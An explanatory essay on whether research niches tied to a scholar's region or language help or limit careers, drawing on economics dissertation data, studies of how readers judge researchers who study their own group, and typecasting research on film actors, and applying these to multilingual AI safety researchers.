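# Research niches tied to a scholar's identity or region: their career effects, and what they predict for multilingual AI safety researchers

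## What is an origin-based research niche, and why does it matter for AI safety careers?

An origin-based research niche is a research topic where people treat a scholar's background (region, language, ethnicity or gender) as part of the scholar's expertise. A Kenyan epidemiologist who studies malaria in Kenya usually works in one, and so does a Black sociologist who studies race. Scholars often get their first grant or post by working on such a topic. Researchers in several sciences have long asked how these niches affect the rest of a career, but the question is new in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm.

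Faruna, a software engineer turned safety researcher in Abuja, Nigeria, entered the field through Nigerian languages. In *LSR* (2026), Faruna found that a Google model refuses dangerous requests less reliably in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala than in English. The test questions draw on what the paper calls "one researcher's knowledge" of how people speak in those languages, so Faruna's background contributed to the research itself. Faruna then proposed a fix in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, supported the initial experiments with coaching and a small grant for computing.

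Faruna later sought funding for *Mechanistic repair of cross lingual safety failures* on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects. Faruna had just begun a remote "predoc", a research apprenticeship before a doctorate, with a laboratory at the University of Toronto. The predoc provides mentorship but no salary, so Faruna requested $36,000, two thirds of it for living costs. Most of the proposed work is still on African languages and Arabic, but the apprenticeship also touches on multi-agent safety, which concerns AI systems that act together and has no particular tie to Nigeria.

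If someone with this record applies a few years later for a research post that doesn't mention language, the employer may see a person who can test and repair AI models, or may typecast the applicant as a person who knows Yoruba. Typecasting means inferring what people can do from the category of work they have done. Moving into broader research is possible. Zheng-Xin Yong, a doctoral student at Brown University who contributed to Southeast Asian language technology "as a Malaysian", moved on to multilingual safety and then to how reasoning training affects safety alignment more broadly. One career cannot show whether the early language work helped, hindered or made no difference.

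### AI safety, alignment and multilingual safety

AI safety covers harm from misuse, accidents and the behaviour of the systems themselves. Companies, universities, governments and charities employ people to work on it, and the ways in are informal. *On ramps for mid career non Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, by a former editor in Russian-language media, describes the usual path: people learn the ideas, attend courses, produce visible work, meet others in the field, volunteer, and eventually become "legible enough for paid work or funding". The essay ranks access to networks as the hardest barrier and foreign credentials as a more tractable one, because a good public project can partly make up for them. It acknowledges that this is one person's view. If that view is roughly right, it explains why a language could matter so much at the start of a career, because it lets an outsider produce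 work that most insiders cannot.

Alignment research is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Some of its standard problems are not specific to any one language, such as sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong) and how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors.

Multilingual AI safety is the study of whether AI systems behave safely in languages other than English, and how to make them do so. The topic exists because safety training rarely happens outside English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tilt toward English in the academic literature. The topic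 also overlaps with alignment. For example, *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) studies a general alignment problem across languages, and an employer could classify that work as either multilingual safety or alignment.

### Niches and channelling

Whether a topic is an origin-based niche depends on how others treat the person working on it. A Norwegian and a Nigerian might both test a chatbot in Hausa. If a funder counts the Nigerian's upbringing as a qualification but asks the Norwegian for a language certificate, the topic is an origin-based niche for the Nigerian and an ordinary specialty for the Norwegian.

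Channelling is when pressure or incentives from other people, rather than a scholar's own preference, move the scholar towards an origin-based niche. In *Who Is a South Asianist?*, Bandeh-Ahmadi and Huacuja Alonso describe their own experience of this pressure. Bandeh-Ahmadi, an Iranian American anthropologist, wanted to study how anthropologists work and settled on India, but people around her suggested Iran, where they imagined the research would be "easier". A grant reviewer later denied her the points for learning a foreign language, Hindi, because she already spoke Farsi. Huacuja Alonso grew up on the US–Mexico border and writes about radio in India and Pakistan. When she interviewed for a post in South Asian history, a professor asked whether she planned to do research on Latino topics later. Their essay is good evidence that the pressure exists, but since both women resisted it, the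 essay is a poor guide to how often it succeeds.

Scholars can be channelled into a niche without prejudice, or even a conversation. *Gender and the influence of research environment in topic selection* (2024) assumes that departments expose newcomers to certain questions and approaches, which is enough to influence their choice of topic. Well-intentioned funding can influence it too. Usman (2026), in *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety*, urges safety programmes to recruit speakers of Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, and *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) calls for more funding and computing power for multilingual safety research. If funders agree, a Hausa speaker who hasn't settled on a topic will find multilingual safety projects easier to fund than others. Her CV won't show whether she chose one from conviction or because it came with a stipend.

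### Entry and mobility

Entry means getting a first paid or recognised position in a field, not just taking part in a project. In March 2026 the GSMA, the trade body of mobile network operators, and Zindi, a data-science platform, invited people across Africa to probe AI models for unsafe behaviour in African languages, as tech.africa reports in *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 people took part, and work by 307 of them reached the final collection. They contributed to AI safety, but contributing to a dataset is not a position, and the participation figures don't show how many later got one. Faruna's apprenticeship is a borderline case because it is recognised but unpaid, so it would count in a survey of affiliations but not in a survey of salaries.

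Mobility means being able to move later to other topics, employers or senior roles in the same wider field. Someone can move in one of these ways without moving in the others. According to a profile by MBZUAI (2026), an AI university in Abu Dhabi, Atnafu Lambebo Tonja went from Ethiopia to a doctorate in Mexico and then a postdoctoral post in Abu Dhabi, working on language technology throughout. He has changed employers and countries but hardly changed topic, and nothing in the profile suggests that he wanted to. Since mobility is an ability, staying in a niche does not prove that someone lacks it. A better measure would be the share of people trying to leave a niche who succeed, but career records seldom include failed applications.

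Researchers have to measure entry and mobility separately because one can rise while the other falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people want to become safety researchers. If none of them does niche work, 10 enter the field and 5 of those later reach general alignment research. If all of them do niche work, 30 enter and 6 reach it. Someone who studies entry will find that niche work tripled the chances of getting in. Someone who follows only the people who got in will find that the share who moved on fell from a half to a fifth, and will conclude that the niche holds people back. But out of the original 100, one more person reaches general alignment research with niche work than without it.

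The last count also combines people who lose from the niche with people who gain. If the one-in-five rate applies to everybody who entered through the niche, then of the 10 people who would have got in anyway, 2 move on to a broader career instead of 5. Of the 20 who got in only because of the niche, 4 do. Three people have therefore lost a broader career and four have gained one. That is slightly positive for a funder, but an applicant with a good chance of getting in by another route has reason to be wary.

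### What the niche might do, and the comparison that would tell

Origin-based work might help more people enter alignment research. A first project can bring a publication, contacts and portable skills, which employers working on other topics also recognise and use. Faruna's repair method, for example, works on a model's internal representations, which researchers also study for purposes unrelated to language.

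An origin-based niche might also limit a researcher's career if employers typecast them or the field gives the topic less credit. Oladimeji, who leads AI safety work in Nigeria, writes in *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* (2026) that the most common response to this description is a polite pause, as if the listener doubted that it was really AI safety. This is weak evidence, but it suggests checking whether people who hire and fund researchers share that doubt. A niche could also ease entry into the field and later restrict mobility, as in the invented figures above.

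Finally, the niche might have no effect of its own. People who choose, or are chosen for, origin-based topics already differ from other researchers, and those differences could produce any later gap between the groups. This is called a selection effect, and it can make the niche look either harmful or helpful. A researcher in northern Nigeria may have fewer contacts, less money and a weaker passport than one in London, and would then find it harder to change jobs whatever the topic. Someone who gets a paper into a major conference's workshop without an institutional salary is probably unusually determined, and might have prospered on any subject.

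To tell these answers apart, one would compare the same person with and without the niche work: the same talent, nationality, contacts and ambitions, but in one case a first project on refusals in Yoruba and in the other a first project on, say, sycophancy in English. Call the later outcome Y₁ with the niche work and Y₀ without it. The effect of the niche on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, and nobody can observe both numbers, because the person has only one career. What a researcher can observe is the gap between the average outcome of people who did niche work and the average outcome of people who did not. That gap is a sum:

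observed gap = (average Y₁ − average Y₀, both for niche researchers) + (average Y₀ for niche researchers − average Y₀ for everyone else)

The bracket containing Y₁ is the effect of the niche on those who took it up. The bracket with only Y₀ is the selection effect, the gap that would have separated the two groups if nobody had done niche work. An observed gap of zero might mean that neither effect exists, or that a benefit and a disadvantage cancel out.

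Comparing real people quickly runs into this difficulty. The Russian-speaking editor differs from Faruna in more than the lack of a niche. The editor entered AI safety by publishing small tests of AI agents, without specialising in Russian, but also lives in the United States and had spent fifteen years in the media, while Faruna is an engineer in Abuja. Programmes are just as hard to compare. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a route in Cape Town into research on cooperation involving AI systems that doesn't centre on a language specialism. If its fellows later moved more freely than the GSMA challenge's participants, the reason could be the subject, or it could be that the fellowship selects its members while the challenge is open to anyone.

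Counting who works on what doesn't help much either. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, looked up the 50 most prominent authors for each of 15 keywords in the main archive of language technology research. Women were on average 34% of the authors under "fairness", "bias" and "ethics", and 18% under the other twelve keywords, which included "machine translation". We would see the same gap whether fairness research had brought in women whom the field would otherwise have lost or had drawn them away from machine translation.

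A comparison across groups can also mix up two kinds of disadvantage. A topic penalty is a lower reward for work on a topic, whoever does it. An identity penalty is a lower reward for a person's work because of who they are, whatever the topic. Nigerians who study Hausa differ from Americans who study sycophancy in both topic and identity, so comparing the two groups can't separate the penalties. If Nigerian researchers face an identity penalty, changing topic will not remove it.

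A funder could come close to the ideal comparison by randomly assigning multilingual or general projects to applicants who are equally able and willing to do either, then following everyone for ten years. No study has done this or observed the missing comparison directly, so the evidence is indirect. Multilingual safety is also too young to have many long careers to examine. The paper that Yong describes as seminal for multilingual red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) dates from 2023.

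Older fields have a longer record of how such niches affect careers. In area studies, where university research and teaching are organised around a world region and its languages, universities have valued scholars for knowing a place for decades. Research on race and gender includes data on how work is rewarded. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020), summarising earlier studies, notes that Black scientists more often propose work on community and population health to the US National Institutes of Health, and that the agency funds white researchers' proposals at a higher rate. Region-based global health research, in which scientists study disease in their own countries, often with foreign money and foreign senior partners, comes closest to Faruna's position. In both cases, a local researcher supplies knowledge that a distant institution lacks and depends on that institution for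 the next step.

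## Do scholars choose to study their own group or region, or are they steered there?

Scholars often study topics that match their backgrounds, as when Black scientists propose work on community health. In a study of millions of papers, Kozlowski and colleagues found that race and gender together predict research topics better than either does alone. The match doesn't show whether the scholars wanted those topics or gave up others to work on them.

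Economics has some of the best data. Students in US doctoral programmes usually take a year or two of shared courses before they pick a field, so many choose after joining a department. Each dissertation also has subject codes that researchers can count.

### Region of origin and field in economics

Singhal and Sierminska (2025), in *Who Studies What?*, gathered data on 8,848 people who earned economics doctorates at US universities between 2009 and 2018. They inferred each person's region of origin mainly from the surname, using a genealogy database that records how common a name is in each country. They sorted the dissertations into ten broad fields by the subject codes their authors chose. Where the codes were missing or pointed to several fields, they used a topic model, which groups abstracts by the words they share. This gave them 8,185 dissertations with a single field.

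Their regressions compare each region with North America, controlling for gender, graduation year, and some features of the department and of the country of origin, such as its colonial history. Economists with Sub-Saharan African surnames were 13.9 percentage points more likely to specialise in a category that combines development, growth and international economics. That is a large gap, since only 13% of all graduates fell into the category. The gap was 6.2 points for South and Central Asia, 5.9 for the Middle East and North Africa, 4.2 for East Asia and 3.3 for Europe. The estimate for Latin America was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

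The rest of the results make it less clear that these economists were studying home. Economists of African origin were also 12.2 points more likely than North Americans to choose macroeconomics or finance, and those from every other region were at least 10 points more likely, though neither field has any particular tie to Africa or Asia. North Americans favoured labour and health economics, and many of them may have been studying home too. The Center for Global Development's *What Economists' Views on "Development" Tell Us About Who Still Dominates Economics* points out that economists split the behaviour of people in rich countries into labour, education, health and so on, while research on poorer countries tends to go under "development". So a Kenyan who writes about wages in Nairobi stands out in the data, but a Chicagoan who writes about wages in Chicago doesn't, even though both are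 studying home.

The African result also depends on how the dissertations are classified. When Singhal and Sierminska classified abstracts by the topic model alone, the gap of 13.9 points fell to zero. When they measured how much of each abstract concerned development and growth, economists of African origin scored 3 points lower than North Americans, though they scored 4 points higher on trade. Singhal and Sierminska suspect that the model groups development and trade keywords differently from the subject codes. This is plausible, because the model placed only 48% of the dissertations coded as development, growth or international economics under its own development and trade topics. It put another 17% under labour, education and health, where one would expect a thesis on school attendance in Ghana to be placed if it were classified only by its words.

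Singhal and Sierminska mention that authors may also choose their codes strategically. A Ghanaian student who expects employers to want her to be a development economist has a reason to code her thesis as development economics. Some of the gap would then come from how people present their research rather than what they study.

### What surnames cannot show

A surname is evidence of ancestry, so the method can't separate a student who grew up in Seoul from a third-generation Korean American who speaks no Korean. It can't identify race either. Black and white Americans share names such as Washington and Andrews, so most African Americans probably count as North American. Singhal and Sierminska checked their method against 1,000 CVs, which should reduce errors about country, but even a correct country doesn't show what a person knows about it.

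The data record a broad field but not the country studied, so a Nigerian who writes about Vietnamese exports looks the same as one who writes about Nigerian farms. This is the biggest gap for the question of origin-based niches. The Sub-Saharan African group is also small, at about 230 people. The larger development gap among women alone, 31.6 points, is best ignored. It rests on roughly 65 people, and the same regression returns a fall of 100 points in microeconomics, which is impossible for a real share.

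### Do minority economists study race?

Antman, Doran and colleagues (2024) examined a related question about race in *Demographic Diversity and Economic Research*, using economics dissertations from 1991 to 2021. They inferred race, ethnicity and gender from the names of 31,223 authors and included 24,723 of them in the main analysis. They counted a dissertation as research on race if it had the subject code for minorities, races, Indigenous peoples and immigrants. About 2% of dissertations had this code.

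In the raw figures, Black authors were somewhat more likely than others to write on race. After Antman and colleagues controlled for gender, graduation year and institution, Black authors were 0.1 points less likely than white authors to do so, which is indistinguishable from no difference. Asian authors were 1.3 points less likely than white authors, a clear difference. Hispanic authors were 0.5 points less likely, though the evidence for this is weak. Weak evidence also suggests that Black and Hispanic women may be an exception.

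So new economists, at least, don't show the match that many people would expect. I would not rely heavily on the figure for Black authors, though.

The estimate averages 2%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to nearly 3%. The software also misclassifies many Black authors as white. Antman and colleagues could not tell foreign students from US citizens either. If Nigerians tend to write on development and African Americans on race, a single "Black" category would obscure both patterns. Still, Black and Hispanic authors in the data wrote on development more often than white authors.

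Even a true zero could reflect opposing pressures that cancel out. Some minority students may want to study race but avoid it because they expect to suffer for choosing an unfashionable topic, while others may take it up because people expect them to. Antman and colleagues also note that earlier studies of known Black academic economists found them concentrated in labour economics. They suggest that the samples explain the contrast, since many people with doctorates never become academics. If so, some of the sorting may happen after the dissertation, when departments decide whom to hire.

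### First-hand accounts of steering

As a doctoral student at King's College London, Chisomo Kalinga couldn't find funding to study how American fiction represents HIV and AIDS. According to SAPIENS's *Who Gets to Study Whom?*, a funding adviser mentioned that a project in Malawi might attract more interest. Kalinga was born in Malawi but left at eight months old and grew up in the United States. After she added a comparison with Malawian literature, she got funding. When she asked why, the adviser replied that the university's postgraduate office wanted projects with a more "diverse" geographical focus. Kalinga doesn't regret the chance to understand Malawi better, but says it took away from a project she was passionate about.

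In a column for Inside Higher Ed, a Black American political scientist who studies Europe writes that when she was a graduate student, faculty at other universities told her they would be willing to hire her if she studied American politics. She adds that departments often advertise posts in US race and politics to attract minority candidates. Her own advisers told her to pick a topic she loved and could stick with. She stayed with Europe, which she had dreamed of working on since she began French at school.

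Anthropologists report similar hints. In the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Denaturalizing Ethnographic Epistemology*, one writer recalls people who assumed a focus on China or advised that a China project would appeal to funders and employers. Scholars who refuse such advice can face doubts and criticism. Bandeh-Ahmadi had already spent a summer in India and was studying Hindi when some faculty questioned whether she was "committed" to working there. Relatives and Latin American academics told Huacuja Alonso that she had abandoned her identity, so the pressure doesn't come only from white colleagues.

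Anthropology also restricts American students. Richard Wilk, an anthropologist at Indiana University, told SAPIENS that US universities still expect most of their foreign graduate students to go home for fieldwork, and often discourage American students from studying American culture. The American students can still choose any other country. Wilk recalls a Mexican anthropologist whose village had received missionaries from the same Midwestern church for more than 75 years. The anthropologist wanted to study the town the missionaries came from and wrote a proposal that Wilk considered outstanding, but found no funding.

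This testimony establishes that channelling happens and shows some of the ways it works. Kalinga's account is the most informative because the topic changed between the refusals and the grant. But SAPIENS raises another explanation even for her case. Researchers have neglected Malawi, so a funder might have paid a white student to go there too. Testing this would require the university's decisions on other students' American and Malawian projects.

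The accounts can't show how common channelling is either, since people who were happy to take the advice have less reason to write about it. The writers also often have to guess at other people's motives. Huacuja Alonso didn't get the job after a professor asked about Latino topics, and she says she doesn't know whether the exchange had anything to do with it.

### The pull towards rich-country questions

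Some economists worry that foreign-born scholars are steered away from studying their home regions. Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist who came to the United States from Turkey at 18, argued in a 2021 column, reprinted in Diplomatic Courier as *Economics Has Another Diversity Problem*, that the West typically absorbs foreign-born economists into an intellectual environment dominated by rich countries' concerns. If that is right, hiring more Nigerian economists at Harvard won't produce much more research on Nigeria.

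In *The Global Distribution of Authorship in Economics Journals*, Aigner, Greenspon and Rodrik (2025) repeat the argument and support it with Laslier's count of 171 empirical articles that three top journals published in 2014. Of the articles with a national focus, 60% used data from the United States. An ambitious economist from any country could see that as a reason to study the United States.

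The evidence for absorption is thin, however. Aigner and colleagues analysed 451,029 articles, but they recorded where authors worked and not where they came from, so they would count a Turkish economist at Harvard as American. Laslier's figure describes what the journals published, and doesn't show that any immigrant changed topic to suit them. Rodrik's column contains a partial counterexample. Most of the faculty in his development economics programme at Harvard come from other countries, such as Peru, Pakistan and Cameroon, and they still work on development, although a development programme is where one would expect to find people who weren't absorbed.

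Absorption and channelling could also affect the same person at different times. A Ghanaian student might write her dissertation on development because her department expects it, then move towards American data before tenure because journals publish more papers that use it. Dissertations would show only the start of that career, so tracing the rest would require following the same economists for years and recording which country each paper is about.

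### How readers judge scholars who study their own group

Channelling would make more sense if readers trusted insiders more, and several experiments have tested whether they do. Meral, Moss-Racusin and van der Toorn (2025), in *More Biased, Yet More Informed?*, ran three with 823 members of the British public. The most useful one varied the researcher's identity and topic independently. Participants read a forum post by a graduate student, Daniel, who mentioned either a male or a female partner. He studied either prejudice against queer people or attentional bias, a psychological topic with no obvious link to sexuality. Participants rated him on scales from 1 to 7.

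Participants rated the gay Daniel who studied anti-queer prejudice as the most biased, at 4.12, while the other three versions scored between 3.33 and 3.50. The gay Daniel who studied attentional bias was among those three, so participants did not rate gay researchers as more biased in general. They thought the straight Daniel who studied anti-queer prejudice was less informed, at 4.27 against roughly 5 for the others, and considered the topic a worse fit for him. Ratings of the quality of the work did not differ significantly.

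Thai, Lizzio-Wilson and Selvanathan (2021), in *Public perceptions of prejudice research*, found a similar mix of reactions in three experiments with 1,317 people on racism, sexism and weight stigma. Readers credited researchers from the affected group with more expertise but suspected them of a personal agenda. Which reaction is stronger may depend on the reader. In two experiments with 621 people, Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021), in *When research is me-search*, found that readers who sympathised with a topic, such as veganism, trusted personally affected researchers more. Unsympathetic readers tended to trust them less, although in the first experiment this drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

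These experiments are sound, but they may not reflect how hiring committees judge scholars. The participants were lay people, and the topics were mostly prejudice, where readers may suspect activism more readily than they would in a Kenyan's study of malaria in Kenya. Meral and colleagues also dropped 110 of the 403 people recruited for the two-topic experiment for misremembering details of the post. That departed from the registered plan and could have skewed the comparison.

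If academics react in a similar way, a scholar faces a trade-off. Bandeh-Ahmadi expected readers to use her background to dismiss anything she wrote about Iran. Two senior academics published Huacuja Alonso's ideas without credit, and she thinks they would have been more careful with a South Asian scholar. She believes that studying one's "own" culture brings some protection, because academics accept that such scholars should be heard and because others in the same position can help.

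### Four causes, and how to tell them apart

Scholars could end up studying their own group or region because of interest, a real advantage in the work, advice from mentors, or the demands of jobs and grants. These causes overlap. Kalinga's adviser, for example, passed on what funders wanted. Asking scholars afterwards won't reveal much about why they chose a topic, because people grow attached to what they work on. The Society for Cultural Anthropology essay describes students who can no longer tell whether a topic interests them or merely makes a plausible story for a grant application.

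To find out whether students choose a topic out of interest, researchers would have to record what students want to study before anyone advises or funds them, and then see what they study when their funding carries no conditions. If Malawian students with unrestricted fellowships chose to study Malawi as often as those who depend on regional grants, the grants would not be the main reason for that choice.

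Any advantage in language and access should depend on a scholar's skills, not ancestry. It would draw a Korean American who speaks Korean towards studying Korea, but not her cousin who doesn't, and it would matter more for interviews than for published statistics. Skills can also lead scholars away from home topics. Singhal and Sierminska found that men with origins in the former Soviet Union were 3.5 percentage points more likely to choose econometrics, which they link to the mathematical tradition of Soviet teaching. Advisers may also overrate the advantage. Bandeh-Ahmadi spoke fluent Farsi but had never been to Iran, and fieldwork there would have meant meeting her extended family for the first time, in a country that had no regular diplomatic relations with her own.

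Researchers could separate the effect of professors' advice from students' own interests by sending professors identical student profiles under different names and asking which topics they recommend. If professors recommend Kenya more often to a student called Wanjiru than to one called Emily with the same languages and interests, they are responding to the name.

If jobs and grants steer scholars toward particular topics, their choices should shift when the funding does. After a rise in advertised posts in race and politics, more minority students should choose that subject, including some who had planned to study something else. Wilk and a colleague, Anne Pyburn, set out to raise $500,000 for grants that help foreign scholars do research in the United States, which could test whether money also draws scholars away from studying their own region. If the grants attract good proposals to study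 American towns, then at least some foreign anthropologists had been doing research at home because they couldn't afford to do it elsewhere.

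## Why can a specialism that wins a first job later limit a career?

An origin-based niche may help scholars early in their careers and hold them back later, whether they chose it or other people steered them into it. A clear specialism helps an unknown candidate because employers can be fairly confident that the person can do at least one thing. Years later, the same specialism can convince employers that the person can do nothing else.

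In 1983, the sociologist Robert Faulkner described this pattern among Hollywood composers. He found that producers and directors tended to confuse what a composer had done with what he could do. Zuckerman, Kim and colleagues developed the idea into a theory of typecasting and tested it on film actors in *Robust Identities or Non-Entities?* (2002), published in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 2003.

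### How typecasting works

An employer with hundreds of applications first decides whom to consider, then compares those people. To be considered, an applicant has to fit the category the employer has in mind. Of 46 posts for sociologists advertised in a professional bulletin in December 2000, 41 were open only to people with particular specialties.

If an employer has no credentials or recommendations to go on, the best evidence that someone fits a category is past work in it, and experience elsewhere can count against them. Most sociologists are good at either statistical work or interviews and observation, so a committee looking for a statistician will tend to reject someone who has published only interview studies. Employers keep making this inference because it is usually right, but it excludes the few people who are good at both, since nobody gives them the chance to prove it.

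Trying to avoid this problem by doing a bit of everything from the start is risky for a novice, according to Zuckerman and colleagues, because an employer can't distinguish a person with many talents from one who has failed at several things. Once people have an established record, employers no longer wonder whether they have any skill, so they take a varied record as a sign of range and a narrow one as a sign of limits. The theory therefore predicts that specialising helps novices more than veterans and closes off other kinds of work more for veterans.

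The theory applies only where skill is hard to judge, credentials are weak, and moving between categories is unusual but possible. It wouldn't apply to doctors, whose specialist training establishes what they can do before they apply for a post. Typecasting should be stronger where agents or recruiters connect candidates with employers, because it is safer for them to put forward someone who obviously fits.

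### A worked example

Suppose an AI company has one team that tests models in Yoruba and another that does general alignment research. Each team interviews anyone it thinks is at least 50% likely to be able to do its work. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a novice applies to the Yoruba team. Before reading the application, the team assumes that 10 in every 100 novices could do the job. The applicant speaks fluent Yoruba and has published one paper on how models refuse requests in it. If 90% of capable novices have a record like this and 10% of the others do, the record is nine times as common among capable novices (a likelihood ratio of 9). Out of 100 novices, 9 of the 10 capable ones and 9 of the other 90 have such a record. Half of the people with this record are capable, so the team now puts the applicant's chance of being capable at 50%, up from 10%, and offers an interview.

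The same calculation is quicker in odds:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 9, or 50%.

A few years later, the same person applies to the general alignment team, which needs to know whether the applicant can do research unrelated to language. The team sees the label "multilingual safety" and believes that 30% of people with that label could. That is below the threshold, so the team doesn't offer an interview.

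This can happen even if the team is neither prejudiced nor mistaken. The label may even have helped a little, since the Yoruba work might have raised the team's estimate from 10% to 30%. If the 30% is accurate, 30 out of every 100 such applicants could do the job, and none of them gets an interview.

Now suppose the applicant has also published one general paper, perhaps on sycophancy in English, and that 80% of people who can do general research have such a paper, compared with 20% of those who can't. Among 100 applicants with the niche label, 24 of the 30 capable ones have a general paper, and so do 14 of the other 70. So 24 of the 38 applicants with both the label and a general paper are capable, or about 63%, which is now enough to get the applicant an interview.

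The effect of one paper depends on the employer's initial belief. If the niche label left the team's belief at 10%, the same paper would raise it only to about 31%. A second, equally informative paper would raise it to 64%, but the second might be less informative, for example if the same senior co-author had done the hard part of both. An applicant also needs time and money to write general papers, and an employer who hired someone for their Yoruba has little reason to fund that work.

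### What happened to 32,141 film actors

Zuckerman and colleagues used the Internet Movie Database to find 32,141 actors credited in English-language feature films released between 1992 and 1994, then checked which of them appeared in another film between 1995 and 1997. They classed the 11,264 actors who had appeared in a film before 1992 as veterans and the other 20,877 as novices. Film acting suits the theory because talent is hard to judge and a drama school certificate counts for little. It is also hard to stay in, as only about 30% of the actors had appeared in another film by 1999.

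To measure how specialised each actor was, the researchers shuffled actors and roles at random 1,000 times and counted how often chance produced as many films in one genre. The rarer this was, the closer the actor's concentration score came to 1. Actors whose only two films were both action films scored 0.71. Samuel L. Jackson scored 0.999, although only six of his twelve films were action films, because the shuffles almost never gave an actor with twelve films that many. Each actor's overall score was their highest across eight genres.

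The main model predicts p, an actor's chance of working in 1995–97, from the concentration score C and a variable V that equals 1 for veterans and 0 for novices:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.16V + 0.65C − 1.08(V × C) + other terms

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of working. The other terms account for how many films the actor had made, how recently, how high they appeared in the credits and how much the films earned, among other things. The effect of concentration is 0.65 for a novice, because V is 0, and 0.65 − 1.08, or −0.43, for a veteran. The standard errors of the two coefficients involving concentration, 0.09 and 0.13, are small enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

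An actor with a concentration of 0.90 is 0.49 above the average of 0.41. For a novice, this difference adds 0.49 × 0.65, or about 0.32, to the log-odds of working, which multiplies the odds by nearly 1.4. The estimated chance of finding work rises from 16.4% to 21.3%. For a veteran, the same difference multiplies the odds by about 0.8, and the chance falls from 38.4% to 33.5%. Both effects are modest, and even a highly specialised veteran was more likely to work again than a specialised novice.

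Specialists were more likely to get further work in their own genre in seven of the eight genres, but they were less likely to get other film work in only two, action and comedy. A high concentration in action films raised an actor's chance of working mainly in action from 5.3% to 22.7%, and cut the chance of other film work from 17.4% to 11.8%.

These results don't show that a narrow start damages a later career. Zuckerman and colleagues compared novices with veterans in the same years and did not track the novices as they became veterans. An actor who began in horror films and then branched out would appear in the data as a successful veteran with low concentration, so the findings are compatible with advice to start narrow and broaden later. They don't show how many of the actors who tried to broaden succeeded, because the database lists the films people made and not the parts they wanted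 or refused.

### Typecasting, skill or contacts?

Specialists might get more work in their genre simply because practice has made them better at it. If so, Zuckerman and colleagues argue, specialising should help more as people gain experience, but it helped less. In thrillers, for example, high concentration tripled a novice's chance of mostly thriller work, from 2.2% to 6.6%, but raised a veteran's only from 8% to 13.9%. This comparison depends on the choice of scale, because the veteran's chance grew less in proportion but more in percentage points (5.9 against 4.4). The overall result doesn't depend on scale, because the effect reverses for veterans.

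Matching is harder to rule out. On this account, people try different kinds of work until they and their employers discover what suits them. Veterans with varied records would then find more work because they are more versatile, and the weaker actors who tried everything would already have left. Zuckerman and colleagues tested this on novices. If employers were still finding out what novices could do, an early success in one genre shouldn't stop them from trying an actor in another. But novices who specialised in comedy were less likely to work in other genres. The pattern was borderline for action and absent in the rest, so the evidence against matching comes mainly from comedy. Even there, some actors may have been worse at drama or preferred to stay in comedy.

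The interviews make typecasting more plausible. Casting directors do the screening and would probably defend it if they thought it was accurate, but one said "we're all guilty" of typecasting. Another had pushed for an actress when the film-makers doubted she could be sexy or believable, and said she now wins awards almost every year. In a second round of 13 interviews, five casting directors agreed that actors were right to complain, five treated typecasting as part of the business, and three had little sympathy. One of those three said that really talented actors would not be typecast to that extent. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but even the unsympathetic directors thought the barrier was real.

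Contacts could also explain the pattern for novices and veterans, since a horror specialist may just know the people who make horror films. Zuckerman and colleagues controlled for how much each actor worked with the same directors, and the pattern remained. They had no data on ties to casting directors or agents, so contacts could still explain part of the pattern.

The statistics also leave out typecasting by appearance, which people in the industry described as common. A Black actress at the start of her career said that because of her size and race she would always play "someone's mother, someone poor, the neighbor". *Casting out* (2025), based on interviews with 24 casting directors and 51 performers whom others perceive as non-white, describes a similar problem in French film and television, where employment is highly stratified. A scholar in an origin-based niche could face both kinds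 of typecasting. Publishing on a general topic may help a Nigerian researcher with an employer who judged her by her papers on Yoruba, but it will help less with one who judged her by her name.

### Do academics benefit from specialising?

Typecasting should be weaker in universities than in film studios, because applicants have doctorates and referees, and a hiring committee can read their work. In *Facets of specialization and its relation to career success*, Heiberger, Munoz-Najar Galvez and McFarland (2021) linked more than 80,000 sociology-related dissertations completed at US universities between 1980 and 2015 to the graduates' later publications. They used a topic model to measure what each dissertation was about, how focused it was, how novel its combination of topics was, and how consistent the graduate's later publications were. They measured success by whether the graduate eventually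 became an adviser to doctoral students.

Writing a focused dissertation made no substantial difference to this. Novel combinations of topics did help, as did some single topics, including race, research methods and the "cultural turn", a move in the social sciences towards studying culture and meaning.

This does not fit simple typecasting, which would predict that a novice such as a new sociology PhD needs a narrow, recognisable identity and that an unusual combination of topics confuses employers. Perhaps hiring committees don't need such crude signals because they can read the dissertation. An unusual combination may also stand out more than a conventional topic that hundreds of other graduates share.

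The findings on later publications fit the theory better. According to the University of Stuttgart's *Publishing for the career path* (2021), researchers who stuck to the subject of their doctorate had more than twice the chance of success of those who often changed topic, other things being equal. Publishing many papers on different subjects could even be worse than publishing a few on one. Heiberger and colleagues also found that consistency brought diminishing returns for highly productive scholars. These scholars resemble the veteran actors, although the finding shows a shrinking benefit rather than a penalty.

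Together, the results suggest that employers and readers recognise a sociologist's specialism from a series of papers, and that it needn't be narrow to begin with. A dissertation that combines migration with a new statistical method could start a specialism if its author keeps publishing on the combination.

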